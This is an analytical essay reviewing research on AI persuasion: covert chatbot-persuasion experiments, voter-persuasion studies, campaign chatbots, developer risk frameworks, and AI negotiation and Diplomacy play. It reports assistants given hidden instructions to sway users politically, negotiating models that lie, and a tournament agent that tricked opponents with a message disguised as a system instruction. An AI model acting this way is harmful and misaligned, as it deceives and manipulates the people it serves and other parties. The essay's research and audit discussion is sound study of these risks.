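average effect on a population = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

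In paid experiments, close to 100% of participants have a conversation with the AI, because researchers recruit them and set it up. The large effects in those experiments therefore estimate only how much a conversation moves the people who have one. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one voter in a hundred has one, the electorate moves by a tenth of a point on average.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

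Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a service much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants used the service for about four weeks before the main experiment, to build familiarity and trust. Replies came from DeepSeek V3.2, or from Claude Sonnet 5 if the user preferred it.

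In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 users had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The assistant could raise the idea at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, for example when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same assistant without the hidden instructions. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. All three groups earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

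Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the covert chatbot a good chance of changing people's opinions. American politicians rarely discuss it, so opinions should be easier to move, and it is relevant to everyday questions about money and work. A company might also plausibly promote it, since AI developers have taken an interest in it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Participants rated three statements about a guaranteed income on five-point scales, and the researchers combined the ratings into one index. Positive numbers in the table are shifts towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95% intervals in brackets.

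| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Index, in points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| View of a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had preregistered, and their weekly surveys detected no effect in any of the eight weeks.

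### Half the people, a fifth of the effect

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news page and suggested economic topics for conversation. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. Without those additions, the group would have taken another 11 weeks to reach that share.

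Some of the mentions didn't clearly argue the assigned side. If we count only conversations that did, the hidden instructions raised the share of people reached by 51 percentage points among those who completed the final survey. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect per person reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The interval around this estimate runs from 0 to 0.14. The division assumes that the instructions had no effect on people who never heard the argument, which seems safe.

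If the people reached had moved as much as those who had the open conversation, the group average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the message cut it by another factor of five, from 0.18 to 0.034. The larger proportional loss came after the message had arrived, although popular accounts of this kind of result tend to stress that political conversations are rare.

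Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained, detailed argument. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. People the covert chatbot reached encountered its case in about 2.7 conversations on average, so they read perhaps 150 such words over two months, not far short of the open conversation's total. Word count alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. Having an objection answered is a different experience from reading two sentences about basic income at the end of a reply about a tax return.

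Timing also favoured the open conversation, because its participants rated their views again as soon as it ended, while many people in the covert group had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier. Among those with a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.14 per person reached, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Among those with one in the week before the survey, it was 0.09. These comparisons aren't randomised, because people's own use of the service determined who had a recent opening, but they suggest that some of the covert effect had faded.

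The open conversation's effect would have faded too, but nobody knows by how much, because the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later when the covert effect turned out to be so small. In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of a chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks. If the same share of the 0.36 had lasted, the open conversation would still have had about six times the covert group's average effect.

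Two other tests count against the explanations that the hidden instructions were badly written or that the models were poor at arguing about this subject. In a separate experiment on Prolific, single conversations about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Before the main experiment, the researchers had also paid the 4,423 users to discuss social media with an assistant. For about half of them, the assistant secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, while for the rest it gave a balanced account. The slanted assistant moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, an effect that fell to 0.10 after three weeks and almost nothing after nine. A covert slant can therefore change views when users discuss the subject at some length.

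More exposure didn't seem to make people more persuaded. The researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message was weak. But it isn't strong evidence that repetition is useless, because if every conversation had added the same small amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this experiment to detect.

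### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 in each case. The open conversation had a much larger effect on these impressions, at 1.28 standard deviations for bias and 1.55 for trying to persuade.

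Velez and colleagues argue that a company's subtle efforts to persuade users achieve little, while forceful ones are easier for users to notice and for outsiders to detect by comparing a chatbot's answers over time. The argument seems right for forceful persuasion. It is less clear that subtle persuasion would drive users away, because the covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Being paid for ten conversations a week may have kept some dissatisfied users from leaving. But users also have reasons to stay with a commercial assistant, such as its record of their past conversations and its place in their daily work.

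In some respects, the design made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to use the service, added features that created openings and chose a subject on which people held weak views. In other respects, it made persuasion harder than it would be for a determined company. The instructions were restrained, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only 11% of the conversations where a classifier found an opening, so a bolder assistant could have raised it far more often. The researchers also changed only the instructions, whereas a company could retrain the model or make it favour some sources in web searches. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more wary.

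### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested AI persuasion on choices that voters were about to make. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to stay respectful, rely on facts and tailor its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. They ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around the 2025 national elections, and in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

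In the United States, the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about 10 points. The American effects were presumably smaller because voters had already heard a lot about both candidates. About a third of the initial shift remained at a follow-up weeks later, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. As in the British experiments on policy, the models persuaded mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong. The Spokesman-Review reports that models arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

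*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on this work and the British experiments, suggests that the shifts AI produces are on a different scale from the modest ones that can already matter in close races. That is fair for one conversation, since even the American effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. But an AI campaign might not move an electorate further than an advertising campaign, because an advertisement can reach tens of millions of people who never asked to see it. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and had agreed to take part. If a campaign could get 1% of opposing American voters to have such a conversation, and a third of a 4-point shift lasted, the average opposing voter would end up 0.013 points closer to the candidate.

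### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign manager with a fixed budget needs to know what each additional supporter costs:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance that reaching them changes their view

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how much chatbots and advertisements persuade people outside experiments. They first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained a month later. The researchers used the 5-point figure in their cost estimates.

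The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot. Ads on Meta's platforms costing $199.74 produced 55 conversations. A second set of ads offered people $1 to talk and produced 102 conversations for $264.35. The researchers also paid participants on Prolific. Running the chatbot added about 5 cents per conversation. Political practitioners told the researchers that unskippable YouTube ads cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view.

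| Route | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The published 2026 version gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots, and commentators often cite it as evidence that AI persuasion is already cheaper than traditional persuasion. The comparison depends almost entirely on the third column, where Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement would have only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, while a chatbot would keep all of it.

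The 1% was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The median was 14% and the highest 60%. The researchers chose the lowest because campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate what persuades people. With the median, the advertisement's effect would be 0.7 points and its cost per persuaded voter about $7, roughly a seventh of what the cheapest chatbot route costs.

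Suppose instead that advertisements and chatbots both keep the same fraction *k* of their survey effect. The advertisement then costs $1 ÷ *k* per persuaded voter and the chatbot costs $48 ÷ *k* to $74 ÷ *k*, so the chatbot costs about 50 to 75 times as much whatever *k* is. Even if chatbots keep their full effect, they are cheaper only when advertisements keep less than about 1% to 2% of theirs.

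Chatbots probably keep more of their effect outside experiments than advertisements do, because people typing replies are paying attention, while people waiting for a video may not be. But the researchers found signs that the effect would shrink for chatbots too. The survey effect came from Prolific participants, who were more willing to engage than the people who arrived through Meta. Newer models help only a little. If a chatbot were 50% more persuasive, as in the later comparison with a tuition advertisement, the lowest figure would fall from $48 to $32.

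Scale is another constraint. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 people. The researchers consider this an upper limit because people may respond more readily to a university than to a campaign. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and win 21,000 of them on the pessimistic 1% assumption, or about 294,000 on the experts' median assumption.

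In these estimates, a "persuaded voter" is someone who changes their answer to a policy question. Fewer people would change whom they vote for.

### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used conversational AI mainly in text messages. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a Republican strategist says that a person normally writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns whose chatbots hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one of these chatbots even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

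The companies that sell these systems have released some figures. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a political committee in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race hired Convos to message more than 1 million voters, which led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Vector Political told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both conversation rates are around 1%, close to what Chen and colleagues found with advertisements on Meta.

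If each of the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin had the 5-point lasting effect from the survey experiments, the committee's candidate would have gained about 500 votes. She won by a large margin, so her victory is not evidence that the chatbot mattered, though it could have mattered in a race decided by a few hundred votes. But the people who reply to a campaign's text are unlikely to be typical voters. Some already support the candidate, so the campaign can only mobilise them.

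More competition for attention may also lower the response rate. Jessica Alter, who chairs a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message if a voter is dealing with a virtual assistant. Disclosure may not reduce persuasion much, since Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in the immigration experiment between a chatbot that said it was an AI and one that claimed to be human.

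### Voters who ask

Voters also sought advice from chatbots on their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to vote strategically to stop a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democratic contender. By November, McQue (2026) was reporting that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

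Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published figures on how common such conversations are. The late September figures come from its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, and the Election Day figures from its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The spring figure is from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used data Anthropic released.

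| Period in 2026 | Type of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| One week in late September | Touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| One week in late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| One week in late September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | about 10% |
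| Election Day | About elections or voting | more than 5% |

The spring figure uses a narrower definition than the 5.75%, so the two don't show a tenfold rise over the summer. The share of conversations about elections or voting did rise about tenfold between late September and Election Day. The 0.01% is a very rough estimate because it represents about 25 of 250,000 conversations. Claude's users may also differ from those of other chatbots.

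Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations in the spring ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options, or for a decision, in lower-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters know least about these contests, so they are probably easier to influence, as students were in discussions with GPT-4.5 about questions they were unsure of.

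Campaigns have noticed that voters ask chatbots about politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republican economic message than of the Democratic one. The study's explanation was that models reproduce a message more coherently when a party repeats it consistently in its campaign material, official records and press coverage. A party that made its message more consistent for this reason would be trying to influence voters through the text that chatbots draw on, without running a chatbot of its own.

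### Whether attention stays scarce

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects bottlenecks like these to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad.

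The evidence supports him where a persuader has to approach strangers. Text messages and Meta advertisements both produced conversations with only around 1% of the people they reached. A model may have learned a great deal from text about how to win an argument, but that knowledge gives it no power over the other 99%, who never read the argument. It might help a little with writing a first message that people answer, though vendors and campaigns already put a lot of effort into that.

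A company that runs a popular assistant already has people's attention, so its influence is limited instead by how often a subject comes up and how much the assistant can say before users object. Only 0.04% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' service concerned abortion, 0.3% immigration and 0.7% the midterms, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. Those shares rose sharply but briefly on Election Day, and they will grow if people turn to assistants for more of their decisions.

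Small effects matter more in close elections. Imagine a state with 5 million voters, 1 million of whom use the same assistant. If a covert instruction led 1% of those users to switch from one candidate to the other, those 10,000 people would change the margin by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. Some elections are closer than that. But the 1% is an estimate for a policy about which people had weak views, and its interval includes zero. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where voters have firmer preferences. A company would also be risking a scandal, and would find it hard to know whether an effect this small had occurred.

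A more worrying case is an assistant that slants its answers when users bring up an election themselves. The field experiment didn't test this, because its assistant introduced basic income into conversations about other things. The test with social media is closer, since users were already discussing the subject, and the covert slant had an effect of 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced account. A voter who asks about a judicial race the evening before the election is already paying attention, and the effect has little time to fade. There are still few such conversations, but most people know nothing about the candidates.

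The main protection is detecting interference. Researchers can ask an assistant the same political questions every week and look for changes in its answers, and Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits of this kind. Crude interference is easy to spot. In May 2025, users noticed when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Auditors would find it harder to catch an assistant that treated some users differently based on what it remembered about them, because an auditor's account would have no such history.

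### How developers classify the risk

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on whether to count persuasion among the most serious risks of AI. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticise that assessment because it relied mainly on how persuasive raters thought a message was, which seldom predicts well whether the message changes minds. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the tests and safeguards a powerful new model needs. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, investigations of misuse, and limits on using the models for political campaigning.

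Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its equivalent policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company's nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro are an example of testing for such an ability.

The companies' approaches probably differ partly because they see the danger differently. Limits on use make sense if the risk comes from people who run persuasion campaigns, because campaigns need many conversations, which a developer can monitor on its own service. Anthropic, which also relies on usage rules, found that about 0.002% of US conversations in late September violated its election policies. A capability threshold makes more sense if a model could do serious harm in a few conversations with the right people, or if others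 might obtain a copy and run it where the developer can't monitor it.

Neither approach fully addresses the problem of reach. A test on paid participants measures how persuasive a model is once a conversation starts, and Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluations also measure how often users encounter persuasive content in ordinary use. Usage rules restrict a developer's customers but don't stop the developer from changing its own assistant's instructions, so outside audits would still be needed even if every customer followed the rules.

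## Negotiation, deception and alliances

Negotiators, allies and swindlers also get what they want largely through words. If success at persuasion reflects a general social skill learned from text, the same models should do well in these roles. Researchers have tested AI at bargaining over money, at the alliance game Diplomacy, at games in which some players hide their identity, and at writing scam emails. AI matched or beat trained people in several of these tests, but often with help beyond what it had learned from text, such as a planning system, practice games or instructions that people had refined by trial and error.

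### Why persuasion may be an easy case

Several features of the persuasion experiments may have suited language models:

- The whole task is writing, so the model never has to turn words into another kind of action.
- Text contains a great many examples of people persuading each other.
- A conversation lasts about a quarter of an hour, so the model doesn't have to keep to a plan for long.
- A weak argument costs the persuader almost nothing, and the next message can try another.
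- The listener loses little by agreeing.
- Post-training already rewards replies that people like, and a likeable reply is often a persuasive one.

These hypotheses give a rough idea of which tasks should be hardest, but the experiments below differ in too many ways to test each hypothesis separately.

| Condition | Persuasion by chat | Bargaining | Diplomacy | Hidden-role games | Scam messages |
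|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is all writing | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Many examples in text | Yes | Some | Some | Some | Yes |
| Short exchanges | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Mistakes cost little | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Listener has no stake in resisting | Yes | No | No | No | No, but may not realise it |
| Being likeable helps | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Probably |

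If the conditions matter, skill at persuasion should carry over best to scam messages and worst to the game Diplomacy. Training a model to be likeable could even put it at a disadvantage when the other side wants its money or territory.

### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had GPT-5 negotiate with students who were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. They measured each side's gain as the value of the deal minus what that side would have got by walking away. A negotiator's share is then

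share = own gain ÷ (own gain + other side's gain)

Suppose a seller could get $200,000 elsewhere and a buyer would pay up to $300,000. At a price of $240,000, the seller gains $40,000 and the buyer gains $60,000, which are 40% and 60% of the total gain.

GPT-5 and the students split the gains in almost this proportion when they bargained over the price of a property. Across 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3% on average and the students 39.7%. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, and students never played this scenario against each other, so part of GPT-5's lead may have come from the buyer's position.

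The second scenario was a job offer with several terms to settle. Both sides could gain by trading concessions on terms they valued differently, such as salary and location. The students took 53.8% and GPT-5 46.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant over 40 negotiations. This comparison is fairer because the researchers balanced the roles. The students had also just been coached in this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had a planning aid that tracked what the other side seemed to want and set goals and tactics for each round. GPT-5 did about as well as the students, a weaker result than AI's clear lead over champion debaters at changing opinions.

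To see how much the planning aid contributed, Zhu and colleagues had two copies of the same model negotiate another job offer. The table shows the copies' joint gain as a percentage of the maximum. Pairs of students averaged 87.4%.

| Model | No planning aid | With planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
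| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The aid added about 10 points for the weaker negotiators and very little for GPT-5, perhaps because GPT-5 already did this sort of planning. Two copies of a model may understand each other unusually well, so GPT-5's 96% doesn't show that it would reach equally good deals with a person.

Some of the progress between generations of models may come from better arithmetic rather than a better understanding of people. In contests between different models, GPT-4.1 got its calculations right 5.4% of the time and GPT-5 got them right 99.6% of the time. A negotiator that can't add up the value of an offer will make bad trades however well it understands the other side. But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 3 was right only 15.3% of the time and still did about as well as the students without the planning aid.

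The models also lied, some much more than others. Another language model estimated the rate of lying at about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Negotiators that lied more than their opponents did slightly better. A difference of one standard deviation in lying was associated with getting about 1.9 percentage points more of the gains. This is only a correlation, and the negotiators were all models, which may be easier to fool than people.

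### What worked in a negotiation tournament

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other in a tournament. The agents negotiated over a tenancy, a job and the sale of a chair. They all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so all had learned the same things from text. The 2025 report covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

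The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals. When several terms were negotiable, they also earned more and created more joint gain. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones.

These findings are compatible because an agent earns nothing when a negotiation ends without a deal. Suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its deals and earns 48 points from each, while a cold agent closes 60% and earns 55. The warm agent averages 38.4 points per negotiation and the cold one 33. MIT Sloan describes one agent that was told to use "ruthless tactics" and whose opponents routinely walked away. Another, called Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport and then use what it had learned to get as much as possible from the deal,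 and it did well.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared at length before each negotiation. Its instructions made it work out its goals, the value of each item, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for its own gains and the 97th for the impression it left on opponents.

The agent that gained most for itself sent opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, which got them to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. Opponents rated it among the worst agents to deal with. A human negotiator would be much less likely to fall for the disguised message, so success in contests among AI agents can be a poor guide to success with people.

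Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, 1,550 times in all. People's ratings of these negotiations correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings by AI. That suggests warmth may make a good impression on people too, but it doesn't show that warm agents got better terms from them.

GPT-4o-mini could presumably have explained why preparation and rapport matter, since books on negotiation often cover both. But it negotiated far better with some instructions than with others, and the contestants had refined their instructions in practice negotiations. The winning agent succeeded partly because of knowledge from text, but a person had decided how to use that knowledge.

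### Stronger models and better prices

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, from ping-pong balls to a snowboard. AI agents then traded for them without further human involvement. The company ran four versions of the market, but people exchanged the goods from only one, in which everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5.

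For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the average price was about $20. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining got no significant advantage, though an experiment with 69 participants could have missed a modest one. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller difference in retail bargaining, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more.

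The employees didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 who had each model in one of the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. An AI that bargained slightly better than its opponents could therefore gain a little from each of many deals without meeting much resistance. But these were friendly trades between colleagues, and a company would probably check its suppliers' prices more carefully.

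### Bargaining without words

AI agents can bargain well using only numerical offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested agents negotiating supply contracts. When the researchers turned off messages, agents still reached agreement 96.4% of the time. The strongest models achieved 98.3% of the available gains and the weakest tier 87.7%. Removing messages shifted some models' deals towards the buyer and others' towards the seller, but the buyer's average share changed little. At least in this setting, stronger models' advantage can't depend mainly on rhetoric.

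Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people and two language models with a statistical program that had learned nothing from text. Groups of three traded coloured chips, and each player privately valued most of the colours differently. The program kept a list of what the other players' chips might be worth to them, and crossed off values that didn't fit the offers they accepted or refused. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain:

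expected gain = chance that someone accepts × own gain if they do

A trade worth $2 with a 30% chance of acceptance has an expected gain of 60 cents, while one worth 50 cents with a 90% chance has an expected gain of 45 cents. The program would propose the first trade, even though it would often be refused.

Groups of these programs achieved 74% to 80% of the maximum joint gain. In the medium-difficulty game, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%. GPT-4o made cautious, generous offers that other copies usually accepted. The game suited the programs, which knew exactly how the values had been drawn. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and each type of player played only its own kind, so the results don't show which would win against the others. But they show that good bargaining can come from tracking what others want and calculating odds, with no knowledge of rhetoric.

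Older and smaller models often gave away too much. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people bargaining over a price settled at about $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, even when they were the seller. Some AI sellers also revealed their lowest price early, against instructions. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), Oh, Aghazada and colleagues substantially improved models' bargaining by using prompts and fine-tuning to give them feedback based on economic measures of how well they had done. Like training on people's reactions to persuasive messages, this feedback gives a model information about results that ordinary text mostly lacks.

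### How Cicero played Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players compete for cities and regions called supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then all give their orders at the same time. Players often need support from each other's armies to advance, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. A good player has to choose allies, win their trust and judge when they will break their word.

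In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, the first AI to play the full game at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it joined a language model to a separate planning system:

1. Cicero predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planner looked for orders that would do well against those predictions.
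3. For each conversation, it chose an *intent*, which combined Cicero's planned orders with orders the other player might plausibly agree to and that would help Cicero.
4. The language model wrote a message that fitted the intent.
5. Filters rejected messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have weakened Cicero's position.

Cicero recalculated its intents whenever it sent or received a message. Its language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, had learned from internet text and then from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 human games. Its planner was trained by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. An earlier program trained only on games against itself had done badly with human allies whose customs it hadn't learned.

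Experts rated messages in 126 situations to show what the language model needed from the rest of the system.

| Version | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the board position | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With the board position and an intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Cicero then played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Players can win at Diplomacy through strong moves as well as skilled negotiation, so these results are weaker evidence that AI had mastered negotiation and trickery than press reports suggested.

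### Whether Cicero won by talking

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, the messages were ordinary language, bare statements about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind gained a player only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

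They then ran 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums, and Cicero won 20. The win count slightly overstates its skill, because each game had only two to four people and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. Supply centres are better evidence of its skill. Cicero averaged more of them than people did with every country, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

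To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the talks. A suggestion succeeded if it appeared in the recipient's final orders but not in the original plan. People and Cicero each made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people 21.1% of the time, and Cicero persuaded people 10.9% of the time. Those rates represent about 40 successes for people and 60 for Cicero, enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the software that identified the successes made some mistakes.

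Cicero therefore won mainly through strategy. It may have communicated better than these figures suggest, however, because the players knew that an AI was taking part and became good at recognising it, whereas Cicero had played anonymously in the original league. These players suspected lies in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, even though Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did. By their own account, they also lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2.0% of those to other people.

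The games between copies don't show how much Cicero needed language either. Among people who expect to negotiate, a silent or incoherent player might soon have no allies. Meta's Diplodocus, built for a version of the game without messages, shows how well an AI can play using only moves in that setting. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who also worked on Cicero, says Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling".

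Cicero needed a planner, practice against itself and records of human games in addition to knowledge from text. Its language model was very small by current standards, though, so a modern one might persuade allies much better.

### The cost of being taken for an AI

The suspicion Cicero faced may be a general obstacle for an AI that needs allies. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points worth money. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The 2,234 participants saw each opponent labelled as human or AI, but every opponent was human.

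In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. They joined slightly fewer agreements (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap came from worse terms when they did join. When people labelled as human made the opening proposal to one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap showed little sign of closing over ten rounds and was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person.

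Since all the participants were human, the penalty had nothing to do with bargaining skill. Skill at persuasion might help an AI overcome it, but the experiment couldn't test this because participants negotiated by choosing splits on a grid, not by talking. An AI could also avoid the penalty by passing as human, as Cicero did in the league.

### General-purpose models at Diplomacy

Newer language models can play Diplomacy without a separate planner or special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, and o3 and Kimi-K2 did best, though about 6% to 14% of their orders were invalid.

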